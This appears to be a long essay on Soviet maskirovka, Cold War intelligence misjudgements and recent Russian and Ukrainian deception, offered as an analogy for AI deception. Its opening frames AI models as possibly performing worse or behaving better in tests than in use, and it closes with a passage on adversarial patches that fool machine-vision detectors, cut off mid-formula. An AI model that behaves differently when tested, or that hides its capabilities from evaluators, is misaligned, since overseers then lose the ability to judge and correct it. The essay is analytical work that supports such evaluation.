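# Soviet maskirovka and military deception as an analogy for AI deception

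## What maskirovka is, and how the Red Army used it against Germany, 1924–1945

Maskirovka is the Soviet and Russian term for planned military deception, which hides real forces while showing an opponent false ones. Its history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because people who test AI models can face a problem much like that of the intelligence analysts who tried to judge the Red Army. A model may perform worse or behave better in tests than in use, and a company or state may conceal what its models can do. No sustained work in AI safety appears to build on maskirovka by name, so the comparison has to draw on intelligence history, defence writing and research on testing AI models.

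### Components, principles and levels

Maskirovka means masking. US Army translators in 1955 still rendered it as "camouflage; concealment; disguise", which was too narrow. *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (Pirnie, 1985) lists four components of maskirovka in the Red Army's 1939 regulations. Concealment uses camouflage, smoke, darkness and radio silence. Imitation uses dummy tanks, guns and airfields. Demonstrations, or feints, are real movements and attacks away from the main effort. Disinformation uses false messages, orders and newspaper stories. The nearest Western term is "denial and deception", where denial keeps true information from an opponent and deception supplies false information.

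The Red Army took up maskirovka early because the Bolsheviks had come through a civil war with few military resources and wanted anything that would multiply their force, Glantz (2016) argues in *A Deception Primer for the Fledgling Red Army*. He describes a magazine called "Red deceiver", which the army's schools of maskirovka published in February 1923 with a cover slogan praising maskirovka as "not only the shield but also the sword". In 1924 the army's directive for its higher commands set out four principles of operational deception: activity, naturalness, diversity and continuity. Activity and continuity meant that commanders kept trying to shape what the enemy believed about them, in quiet periods as well as before an attack. Diversity meant varying the deceptions so that the enemy couldn't learn a pattern. On naturalness, Beaumont (1982) notes in *Maskirovka* that Soviet planners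 wanted a deception to look plausible and to fit both Soviet doctrine and what the enemy could reasonably expect.

Soviet writers distinguished three levels of maskirovka. At the tactical level, units up to the size of a division mostly concealed themselves. At the operational level, armies and fronts (a Soviet front was a group of armies) hid the place, time and strength of an offensive. At the strategic level, the Supreme High Command and the General Staff deceived the enemy about whole campaigns. The higher levels depended on the lower ones. Armstrong (1988) points out in *Soviet Operational Deception* that a front could hide an offensive only if its smallest units kept camouflage discipline.

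Deception was also a fixed part of planning. A commander received his task from above, heard suggestions from his principal staff officers and made a decision, which was often just a map overlay with a few paragraphs of explanation. That decision included maskirovka, so the staff built it into the formal plan from the start. By the mid-1930s, according to Glantz, field regulations required every operational plan to include a maskirovka plan, and in 1943 new regulations made maskirovka a responsibility of command. The maskirovka plan specified the purpose, the troops and materials, the timetable and the officer in control. To simulate one division, according to Armstrong, the Red Army usually used a real rifle or tank company, a real artillery battery and 10 real vehicles, along with about 100 mock-up tanks and self-propelled guns, some 30 mock-up guns, 60 to 80 mock-up vehicles and a dozen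 mock-up field kitchens.

The meaning of maskirovka widened over time. In the Soviet Military Encyclopedia of 1944, it concerned the presence and disposition of forces, their readiness and their plans. By the 1978 edition, strategic maskirovka included political, economic and diplomatic measures, and aimed to mislead an enemy about political and military capabilities, intentions and timing. Connor (1987), in *Analysis of Deep Attack Operations*, adds that the Soviet term also connoted active control of the enemy.

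### Hiding and showing

Soviet lists of methods mix materials, tactics and aims. Bell and Whaley (1991) offer a cleaner scheme in *Cheating and Deception*, first published in 1982. They define deception as the advantageous distortion of perceived reality and divide it into hiding the real and showing the false. They argue that showing always hides something too, but that hiding almost never involves showing.

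There are three ways to hide something. Masking blends a thing into its background. A Soviet submarine once sailed from Murmansk towards Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, whose noise covered its own. Repackaging makes a thing look like something else, as when a navy disguises an armed frigate as a small freighter. Dazzling blurs the features of something the enemy already knows is there. In 1944 General Patton's staff could not hide that his Third Army was moving to relieve Bastogne, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which existed.

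Showing also has three types. Mimicking copies something real. At Liège in 1914, six German brigades of about 20,000 men wore the badges of five corps, and the Belgians withdrew their infantry because they thought they faced 150,000. Inventing creates something new, such as the dead body that British planners dressed as an officer and put ashore in Spain with false papers. Decoying gives the enemy another possibility to consider, as when an American football quarterback looks left and runs right.

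Computer scientists have borrowed this scheme. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, built software agents that conceal their goal from an observer while moving towards it. From the moves that make progress, one of their methods picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain between several possible destinations. In a trial, 69 people identified the true destination less reliably than with an honest agent, but the destination became clearer with every step. An army massing for an attack faces the same problem, because its preparations become harder to hide as the date approaches.

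### From Khalkhin Gol to Stalingrad

In August 1939 Georgy Zhukov, commanding Soviet forces against the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol on the Manchurian border, moved his troops at night, passed false information by radio and telephone, and achieved complete surprise. The army did not build on this success. Stalin had purged the officers who wrote the regulations of the 1930s, and in the first months of the German invasion Soviet units seldom used more than simple camouflage. They did not plan their first full maskirovka operation until July 1942, near Rzhev, with more than 800 mock-ups and false radio traffic.

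At Stalingrad four months later, the Soviet plan was to break through the weak Romanian armies on either side of the German Sixth Army and surround it. The open steppe offered little cover, each of the two fronts north of the city depended on one main railway line under German observation, and the troops had to cross the Don and the Volga. Crews covered heavy equipment on the trains with tarpaulins, and engineers disguised an ammunition dump as a farming village. Assault troops moved up at night, while army newspapers ran articles about defence.

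The Germans saw much of this but misjudged its size. Their pilots spotted new units south of the Don and bombed the crossings. On 6 November, Foreign Armies East, the German army's intelligence branch for the Soviet front, still expected the main Soviet attack to be against Army Group Centre, hundreds of kilometres away. On 12 November, it thought limited operations against the Romanian Third Army were likely. The Soviet offensive began a week later and led to the destruction of the Sixth Army.

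Even simple facts about the deception are uncertain. Pirnie counts 22 bridges over the Don, of which five were dummies. Other accounts give five real bridges and 17 dummies. Both totals are 22, so somebody probably swapped the real and dummy figures.

### Belorussia, June 1944

According to Connor, a commission of the Soviet State Defence Committee considered three plans for the summer in April 1944: a drive south into the Balkans, a long advance north from Ukraine to the Baltic, and a direct attack on Army Group Centre in Belorussia. Stalin had approved the third by 12 April. German intelligence had identified only the first two. Its analysts were looking south because they relied heavily on the location of the Soviet tank armies, and by Connor's count all five were in Ukraine. The Soviet planners could therefore rely on what the Germans already believed, but they had to move a very large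 force north without disturbing that belief.

On 3 May the General Staff ordered two fronts to simulate troop concentrations from 5 to 15 June. The Third Ukrainian Front, near the Moldavian border, was to show eight to nine divisions that did not exist, and the Third Baltic Front was to stage a similar display south of Pskov. The Ukrainian front's orders were to defend its dummy tanks and artillery with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols, and to photograph the display from the air to check whether it was convincing. Meanwhile, the Soviets kept three real tank armies in place opposite Lvov as "a kind of bluff", a phrase Armstrong quotes. These armies later led an offensive of their own.

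The real build-up moved north behind this screen. When the 5th Guards Tank Army left the Second Ukrainian Front, the troops who stayed behind laid out five false concentration areas for tanks, 12 for artillery and 17 fake fuel dumps. They made tread marks, played engine noise over loudspeakers and sent radio messages from a script left by the tank army's staff, deliberately using weak code for some of the messages. A directive of 29 May ordered the four attacking fronts to redeploy only at night, except for small groups, which could move by day when the weather grounded aircraft. New units kept radio silence and had no contact with civilians. Their pilots did not fly reconnaissance over German territory, and anti-aircraft batteries did not open mass fire on single German scout planes. Front-line troops in the sectors chosen for the assault dug defences and laid false minefields.

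*Stalingrad to Berlin* (Ziemke, 1968) covers the German side in its chapter *The Collapse of the Center*. In early May, Foreign Armies East forecast that the main offensive would go towards the Balkans and that the front north of the Pripyat Marshes, held by Army Group Centre, would stay quiet. On 12 May it added a second offensive to the forecast, towards Lvov, Lublin and Brest. Walter Model, who commanded Army Group North Ukraine in that sector, asked Hitler for the LVI Panzer Corps so that he could strike first. Hitler transferred it on 20 May. In the transfer, Army Group Centre gave up 6 per cent of its front, 88 per cent of its tanks and half of its tank destroyers.

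Ten days later the German Ninth Army reported a Soviet build-up north of Rogachev. On 2 June Foreign Armies East dismissed the activity opposite Army Group Centre as "apparently a deception", although the force there was real. On 14 June Kurt Zeitzler, the army's chief of staff, called a conference on the coming offensive and announced in advance that it would not particularly concern Army Group Centre. Ernst Busch, who commanded that army group, flew to Germany on 20 June to see Hitler about administrative matters.

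The offensive, Operation Bagration, opened on 22 June. The Soviet fronts staggered their attacks over three days so that each would look like an isolated action. The German High Command did not recognise until 28 June that the fronts were heading for Minsk. The Soviet measures fit Bell and Whaley's types of deception fairly well.

| Half | Type | Measure in Belorussia |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Masking | Night marches, radio silence and daytime camouflage for the arriving armies |
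| Hiding | Repackaging | Trenches and false minefields that made an attacking force look like a defending one |
| Hiding | Dazzling | Staggered attacks that blurred the scale of an offensive already under way |
| Showing | Mimicking | Copies of the 5th Guards Tank Army's radio traffic after it had left |
| Showing | Inventing | Eight to nine simulated divisions in the south, with real guns guarding dummy tanks |
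| Showing | Decoying | Three real tank armies opposite Lvov |

Some of these placements are debatable. Bell and Whaley count dummy radio traffic as inventing, but the signallers here copied the habits of an army that existed. The tank armies at Lvov are the most instructive case, because everything about them was real and the Germans still drew a false conclusion.

The Germans greatly underestimated the number of Soviet tanks facing Army Group Centre. Their estimates ran from 400 to 1,800, but the true number was between 4,000 and 5,200. Ziemke gives 4,000. According to Connor, the army group itself had between 200 and 400 tanks and assault guns. Pirnie puts the German losses at about 25 divisions and 350,000 men. The National Interest's *Operation Bagration* gives a figure of more than 400,000 casualties.

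### Where the deception failed

The Red Army hid real forces more reliably than it simulated false ones. The elaborate false concentrations that covered the departure of the 5th Guards Tank Army were not entirely effective, apparently because German agents reported the mock-ups. Even so, German intelligence had not identified the army in its new position by the day of the attack.

The same thing happened on a larger scale near Lvov in July 1944, in the offensive that followed Bagration. Marshal Ivan Konev wanted to shift his tank armies to the centre and right of his front while appearing to mass armour on the left. One of his armies alone set out 453 dummy tanks and 568 dummy guns. Officers in tank crews' uniforms visited villages, pretending to arrange billets, and at night soldiers walked the roads with flashlights to suggest columns of vehicles. The Soviets counted 68 German reconnaissance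 flights over the false areas and some 2,900 shells fired at them. Armstrong checked these claims against German situation maps and found that the Germans had not accepted the false assembly areas, but had also failed to notice several real armies moving away. Konev, who had to estimate what the Germans believed, wrote afterwards that the deception had not fully succeeded. Armstrong thinks it went better than Konev knew.

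Other failures came from geography that camouflage could not hide. Soviet engineers disguised buildings and streets in Moscow in 1941, but German pilots could still recognise the river and the layout of the city. In December 1944 false concentrations drew only part of the Germans' attention away from the Sandomierz bridgehead on the Vistula, because any competent officer could see that it was the best place to attack from. Poor radio security also gave away several Soviet deceptions in 1943.

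### Soviet skill and German self-deception

Pirnie judged Soviet maskirovka unsophisticated but "clever and effective". Its strength was that it targeted the sources German intelligence relied on. By the later years of the war these were mainly radio intercepts, aerial photographs and agents in territory that Germany had once held, and the Soviets withheld information from all three while showing them activity elsewhere. German maps support his judgment. In October 1943 the 3rd Guards Tank Army slipped out of one bridgehead on the Dnieper and moved about 200 kilometres to another, north of Kiev, leaving dummy tanks and routine radio traffic behind. German intelligence was four days late in tracking it. Before Bagration, German intelligence missed three newly arrived armies, and one of these, the Sixth Guards Army, took the defenders near Vitebsk completely by surprise.

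But concealment explains only part of the failure, because in June 1944 the troops at the front were not fooled. Three of Army Group Centre's four armies detected preparations for an attack. A captured Soviet pilot confirmed rumours that Zhukov was in command. On the night of 19 June, partisans laid more than 5,000 mines on roads and railways behind the German lines. The commander of the Ninth Army, Hans Jordan, wrote in its war diary on 22 June that his army had repeatedly warned that the main Soviet offensive of the year was about to strike Belorussia. His superiors had answered only by citing their orders. The warnings stopped at army group headquarters or carried less weight higher up.

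Two beliefs misled the Germans most there, one about Soviet intentions and the other about Soviet capability. German staffs expected the attack in the south, partly, as Armstrong notes, because that was how they would have attacked in the Soviets' place. Ziemke is harsher, describing an "almost hypnotic self-induced delusion" that the offensive would come where the Germans were ready to meet it. Hitler's military advisers had also greatly underestimated Soviet industry and manpower and kept expecting both to run out. In early November 1942 Zeitzler had declared that the Russians had no reserves worth mentioning. An analyst who starts from that premise will tend to treat reports of a second great concentration of troops as exaggeration or bluff.

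The transfer of the LVI Panzer Corps shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. Pirnie presents it as a direct result of false intelligence. In Ziemke's account, Model wanted the corps for an attack of his own and probably saw a chance to take it from a less alert colleague, and reports from Model's headquarters "clarified" the intelligence picture in his favour. Both accounts can be true, because the deception made the centre look safe and Model could use that to get the corps.

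The evidence is also biased. Pirnie worked from published sources, including recent Soviet accounts, and Beaumont observes that Soviet authors had something to gain from a reputation for cunning. German generals had their own reasons to stress the enemy's skill or Hitler's folly. The misreading was also not the only cause of Army Group Centre's destruction. Jordan believed that his army could have stopped the offensive if it had been free to manoeuvre, but Hitler's order to hold every position prevented this. By Ziemke's figures, the Soviets had at least ten times as much armour, artillery and aircraft as the Germans at the first points of assault, so a correct estimate might have saved many divisions but still not held the line.

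Suspecting deception seems not to have protected the Germans in June 1944. Foreign Armies East knew that the Red Army used dummies and feints, but it suspected the wrong troop concentration of being fake. Stalin had made the same mistake. In June 1941 he took reports of the coming German invasion for a Western trick to draw him into war, and in the spring of 1942 he read the signs of a German offensive in Ukraine as a feint because he expected an attack on Moscow.

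## Soviet deception and Western estimates in the Cold War, 1955–1992

After 1945 Western analysts had to judge Soviet strength from outside a closed country, and by the mid-1950s they worried that Moscow might be planting the evidence they relied on. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), an interagency estimate, lists the aims such deception might serve. Moscow might want the Americans to underestimate its strength and so neglect their defences. It might also want them to overestimate it, which could make them too cautious in a crisis or push them into wasteful spending. Over the next few years US estimates erred in both directions.

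### Bombers and missiles

The bomber gap began with sightings of real aircraft. At the May Day parade of 1954, the Soviets showed a single new heavy jet bomber, later known in the West as the Bison. In April 1955, observers at the parade rehearsals saw ten in the air together. According to an *NSC Briefing* (1955), prepared for the US National Security Council on 27 April, the Air Force reasoned that if ten could fly at once, at least 17 must exist, so production must have started about a year earlier than the Americans had thought. It therefore projected 247 bombers by the end of 1957, while the previous forecast had been 50 in service by the middle of that year.

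The famous trick came three months later, at the Moscow Aviation Day in July. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), the Soviets flew the same ten bombers over the reviewing stand six times and the watchers counted 60. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* is more guarded, saying only that the bomber gap was "subsequently attributed" to a deception at the display. The Air Force had already raised its forecast in April, so a repeated flypast in July could have confirmed the high forecast but did not create it.

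The figure then persisted for political reasons. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings in 1956. General Curtis LeMay testified at them that the Soviets would be the stronger side from 1958. That July the new U-2 spy plane photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The Air Force had claimed that almost 100 Bisons existed, but there were none at any of these bases.

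Deception played a clearer part in the missile gap. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite in October, which made Nikita Khrushchev's boasts more believable. On 5 February 1959 he claimed publicly that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". That June two CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact, according to an internal history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The same history compares the forecasts in the main 1959 estimate with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

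| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The Soviets' first intercontinental missile was too unwieldy to make a good weapon, and they decided to deploy very few. American analysts didn't know about that decision. They saw the tests continue and assumed that deployment would follow.

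The Air Force benefited from high estimates because its share of the defence budget depended on a large threat, while the Army and Navy preferred the low end of the range. But self-interest seems to explain only part of the error, because the Air Force figures in the table diverge from the others only from 1962 onwards. Self-interest did more to prolong the dispute. Day's *Of myths and missiles* recounts that Air Force analysts kept arguing that large numbers of missiles could be standing wherever the U-2 had not yet flown. Nobody could refute this without photographing nearly the whole Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy.

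Satellite photographs ended the argument over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The first fully successful mission of the CORONA programme, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had only a handful of missiles. That September, American intelligence sharply lowered its estimate of the Soviet missile force. By then the United States was ahead and had probably been ahead since 1959.

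Mihalka points out in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* that very little direct evidence of Soviet strategic aims has emerged, so historians must compare what Soviet leaders claimed with what they deployed. By that test, Khrushchev's missile claims were clearly a deception. The flypast is harder to classify because the aircraft were real and the Americans came up with the production figures themselves.

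### Cuba, 1962

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, and this time he needed the Americans to underestimate him until the weapons were in place. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) reconstructs the deception from Soviet, Cuban and American accounts. Only five men on the General Staff did the first planning. A colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal so that no typist would see it, and from May to October couriers carried every message about the operation by hand.

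The cover story was that the forces were going to the Arctic. The General Staff called the operation Anadyr, after a river and a bomber base in the far north-east of Siberia. Officers told the troops only that they were going somewhere cold, and told the missile engineers that they were taking intercontinental missiles to Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic nuclear test site. Many units drew skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. When a general in Cuba asked about the winter kit, Anatoly Gribkov of the General Staff answered that tropical clothing could have "given away the game".

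The Soviet ships bound for Cuba loaded at eight ports, at night and behind closed gates. Crews boarded up equipment on deck to look like superstructure, fixed metal sheets around crated missiles to defeat infrared photography, and parked tractors and harvesters where aircraft would see them. Captains learned their destination from a sealed envelope, which they opened at a set point in the Atlantic with a KGB officer watching. Some declared Conakry, in Guinea, as their destination. The soldiers spent most of the 18 to 20 days at sea below deck under tarpaulins, where the temperature reached about 49°C, and they landed in civilian clothes. The missiles then moved inland at night, with escorts in Cuban uniform who gave orders in Spanish. By late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were on the island, four times as many as US intelligence believed.

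A force this large could not be hidden on the ground. The missile carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes in small towns, and refugees brought the news to Florida. The CIA's interviewers there also heard about missiles in caves, Mongolian soldiers and African troops with rings in their noses, and these stories discredited the accurate reports. According to Hansen, Soviet and Cuban intelligence exploited this by leaking accurate information through Cuban exile groups and the exile press in Miami, which they expected the CIA to distrust. Cuban officials also held back some 17,000 letters to the United States that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, then released them all in late September, but the CIA ignored them.

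This part of the story comes from a single source, Domingo Amuchastegui, the only former Cuban intelligence officer who had published an account. The letters also cannot explain the main American misjudgement, because it came before they arrived.

American analysts made that misjudgement in the special estimate of 19 September 1962, when they concluded that the Soviet build-up was meant to protect Fidel Castro's government. They considered medium-range missiles, but thought a submarine base more likely and judged either one "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible, defended their reasoning. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) thought that two or three of the thousand or more reports from human sources in the six months before the missiles were discovered should have made the analysts stop and reconsider, but none of those had arrived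 by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong. Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on the Soviet Union's record of cautious foreign policy. John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, nevertheless suspected missiles.

Soviet diplomats reinforced the error. On 4 September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, whose government had not told him about the missiles, assured Robert Kennedy that Moscow would place no offensive weapons in Cuba. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko gave President Kennedy a similar assurance on 18 October. By then the president had photographic evidence of the missiles, because a U-2 had taken 928 pictures over San Cristóbal in six minutes on 14 October. One of the Soviet planners had claimed that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees, but the Soviet units did not try to hide them from the air until after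 Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October.

In April 1972 Euan Davis and Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning intelligence in Washington, told military planners in *Deception* that the Soviet plan was "not very complicated". It consisted of false statements about what was happening and very tight security over the cargoes. They called it "a masterpiece of security", with no specific leaks about Soviet decisions or what lay below deck, but saw little of the active military deception they would expect in a war with NATO.

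They wrote without the Soviet and Cuban memoirs that Hansen used, and so knew nothing of the parkas or the exile channel, but their view holds up fairly well. Most of the measures on Hansen's list are ways of hiding, and the Arctic story mainly kept Soviet soldiers from talking. Hansen is less convincing when he argues that analysts trained to expect deception could have found the missiles long before the U-2 did. Kent thought any system working from the same evidence could make the same mistake, and the evidence available on 19 September supports him.

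### Reflexive control

The exile leaks are a good example of what the Soviet mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre called reflexive control. One side gives its opponent premises, and the opponent reasons from them to the choice the first side wants. Lefebvre developed the idea in the 1960s while working at a military research institute. Russian military writers later extended it to misleading the computer systems that help commanders decide.

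Lefebvre used a notation for images nested inside one another. T is the situation itself, Tx is X's image of the situation, and Txy is Y's image of X's image. Each letter added on the right stands for another observer's image of everything to its left.

In the Cuban case, let X be the CIA and Y the planners in Moscow and Havana. The actual situation, T, includes the missiles on their way to the island. The CIA's picture of it, Tx, contains a defensive build-up and a belief that exiles are unreliable. The planners cannot see into the CIA, so they work from Txy, their own picture of Tx, in which the CIA distrusts exiles. They send a true report about T through the exiles. The CIA rejects the report because of its source, keeps its false belief that the build-up is defensive, and may trust the next report from Miami even less.

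An analyst could have avoided the deception only by going one level further, to Txyx, the CIA's picture of what the planners knew about the CIA, and asking who might gain from the agency's distrust of exiles. But the planners could also go a level further, and the notation has no rule for where to stop.

The notation shows clearly what went wrong in Kent's estimate. T is the likely American reaction to missiles in Cuba, X is the American analysts, and Y is the Soviet leaders. The analysts judged T correctly, but they assumed the Soviets saw it the same way and so expected Moscow to hold back. Khrushchev underestimated the reaction, so the Soviet view of it (Ty) was wrong, and so was the analysts' picture of that view (Tyx). This mistake did not require Soviet deception.

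### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden far longer than the missiles in Cuba. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The treaty does not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines, medicines and other products of microbiology. Biopreparat did make these products, but it also ran a network of institutes and factories that developed anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. Its deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, later said it employed more than 30,000 people. In Bell and Whaley's terms, this was repackaging,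 because the weapons work was hidden inside an industry that any large country would have. As with Anadyr, the cover also deceived people inside the operation. Many employees believed that the secret part of their work was defence against an American programme, although the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969.

Western governments suspected a breach but had little idea of its size. Their strongest clue was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people. US officials thought spores had escaped from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and sent doctors abroad to present their case. Some Western scientists found this explanation plausible until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The laboratory belonged to the army, not to Biopreparat, so even tracing the outbreak to it would not have exposed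 the civilian network.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to the British during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He described the Biopreparat network and its work on antibiotic-resistant plague. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with his account, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites.

Alibekov had ordered the institutes to clean up beforehand, and his staff used up the visiting experts' time with speeches and long meals. The experts still saw fermenters far larger than the stated research required and chambers for testing aerosols and explosions. At the virus institute in Siberia, a scientist mentioned work on smallpox, which international agreement allowed the Soviet Union to keep only in Moscow, but his superiors denied it. The experts left convinced that the programme was offensive,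 though they had no weapon, no sample and no admission. The mismatch between the equipment and its stated purpose was strong evidence, but it did not establish what the sites had made in the past or whether the work had stopped. Anyone trying to verify an AI programme would face a similar difficulty.

Much of the programme consisted of standby capacity, which made it even harder to prove. By Alibekov's account, the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of mobilisation, so the programme did not need a peacetime stockpile that an inspector might find. He moved to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and gave the fullest description of the system up to then. The same year, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits. These covered civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the main military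 laboratories stayed closed.

### Counterdeception and the cost of suspicion

Before the 1970s, American analysts received almost no training on deception. Davis and Grabo found no entry under "Warning" or "Deception" in the Pentagon library's catalogue. The most useful research came from Barton Whaley, co-author of the scheme of hiding and showing, who collected data on 168 battles fought between 1914 and 1968. The attacker achieved strategic surprise in 61 of them, and Whaley could attribute only four of those surprises to security measures alone. Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82 per cent of the 61. If Davis and Grabo were right about Cuba, it was an unusual case.

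A later study, sponsored by the CIA, expanded the data to 232 engagements and drew maxims from them. The best known is Magruder's principle, named after a Confederate general, which is that it is easier to strengthen what an opponent already believes than to change his mind. Of the 131 cases of deception in the study, 110 matched the victim's beliefs, and 106 of these achieved surprise, as did 17 of the other 21. Jones's lemma, named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones, is that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information that the deceiver does not control.

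The gap between 96 and 81 per cent in the figures for Magruder's principle depends on just eight failures, four in each group, so classifying a few cases differently could remove it. Researchers also already knew how each battle ended when they judged what the victim had believed. The cases come from historical records, which are more likely to include a brilliant ruse than one that nobody noticed, so the real success rate of deception is probably lower.

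Psychological research also supports the principle. Drawing on experiments, Heuer (1981) explains in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that people form an impression quickly and then fit new reports into it. Analysts are especially vulnerable because they start when the evidence is poor and receive the rest in small pieces, none of which seems large enough to change their minds. A deceiver can exploit this habit over years. In the summer of 1968, the Soviets announced military exercises that were cover for the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts accepted them as exercises because the Soviets had long announced their exercises truthfully.

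Heuer doubts that being more suspicious helps analysts much against deception. An analyst who expects deception has to decide which reports are false, and he will usually pick those that don't fit what he already believes. The German staffs did this before Bagration. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack fell into the victim's hands. The victims believed all five sets that were fake and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Ten cases are very few, but they suggest that victims often suspect the wrong documents.

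Excessive suspicion had by then done the CIA serious harm. James Angleton ran its counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. Anatoly Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, convinced him that the KGB had an agent high in the CIA, that it would send false defectors to discredit Golitsyn, and that even the Soviet quarrel with China was staged. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964, the CIA confined him for more than three years before clearing him. A few of the officers who handled him never accepted that verdict. Angleton never found the mole, but his hunt ended the careers of several loyal officers and discouraged the agency from recruiting Soviet sources, since any volunteer might be a plant. According to Heuer, a theory of deception can absorb almost any evidence. If a defector's story checks out, for example, someone who already suspects him can conclude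 that the KGB prepared him well.

Kent had warned of a related temptation, the "worst case" estimate, in which the analyst assumes that the opponent will do everything he is capable of. Nobody can accuse such an analyst of complacency, but his readers either stop listening or become frightened and choose a bad policy.

The CIA estimate of 1957 recommended collecting a lot of information from independent sources, so that a deceiver would have to falsify all of it consistently. Heuer adds that more information often makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate. He recommends that they write out several rival explanations, including one with deception and one without, and check which of these each report helps to distinguish. For each explanation, they should also ask what they would expect to see if it were true, and whether they have seen it.

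During the missile gap debate, Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, used what American contractors told him about building launch sites to estimate what a Soviet force of 500 missiles would require. He concluded that it would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. The CIA had found no sign of them. Air Force officers replied that the collectors must be missing the evidence, and the two sides kept arguing until satellites had photographed the places where the missiles might have been.

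## Russian deception since 2014, and deception with and against AI

### Crimea and the war in Ukraine

By 2014 anyone with a phone could photograph Russian troops. In Crimea that year, Moscow let the world see its soldiers and lied about who they were. On 26 February President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap exercise of 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, which gave foreign analysts something else to watch. The next day armed men in uniforms without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. Putin told reporters on 4 March that they were local self-defence units and that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March, and a month later Putin acknowledged that Russian servicemen had backed the local units. Few Western governments believed the denial, but for the three weeks that Moscow needed, it created doubt about whether Russia had invaded. In Bell and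 Whaley's scheme this was dazzling, since everybody knew that the troops were there.

Russia couldn't hide its preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022. From November 2021 commercial satellite companies published photographs of armour massing near Ukraine. US officials released intelligence they would normally have kept secret, including an estimate that the invasion force could reach 175,000 troops and a warning that Moscow planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. On 15 February 2022 Russia announced that some units were going home, but it invaded nine days later.

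The photographs supported the American estimate of Russia's capability but did not show whether Russia intended to invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* soon after the invasion that French analysts had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Moscow. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. Kent's board had made much the same mistake over Cuba in 1962.

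Since then drone crews have watched the front almost constantly, but both armies still deceive each other. In August 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that, by Ukrainian officials' count, wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) reports that Russia sends up dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overload Ukraine's air defences. It also describes an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recorded voices, and an all-robot force then attacked somewhere else.

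The larger surprises relied on the Russians misreading what they could see. In 2024 Ukraine gathered troops in its Sumy region, apparently to defend it, and then used them to invade the Russian region of Kursk. These troops were real, like the Soviet tank armies opposite Lvov in 1944. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainians hid small drones in lorries, got them close to Russian air bases and used them to destroy aircraft. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, counts a dozen valuable aircraft destroyed.

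Ryan and Singer conclude that "battlefield transparency", a popular phrase for the effect of all these sensors, is probably an overstatement. Ukraine's armed forces supported their research visits, so their examples may favour Ukrainian successes. But their conclusion holds, because an army that could see everything would not have lost those aircraft.

### How a machine-vision system is fooled

A machine-vision detector draws boxes around possible objects in an image, gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and discards boxes that score below a threshold, often about 0.5. A camouflage net lowers the score by covering a vehicle's outline and colours, and an inflatable tank produces a high score where there is no tank. Both can also fool people. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that a computer has calculated to exploit a detector's weaknesses, but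 a person can usually still see the vehicle with a garish pattern on it.

The method dates from 2017, when Brown and colleagues designed a sticker that could dominate an image classifier's answer. Two years later Thys and colleagues used a printed square to hide the person holding it from a detector. The designer of a patch is trying to solve this problem:

minimise over p: E[ c( x ⊕ t(p) ) ]

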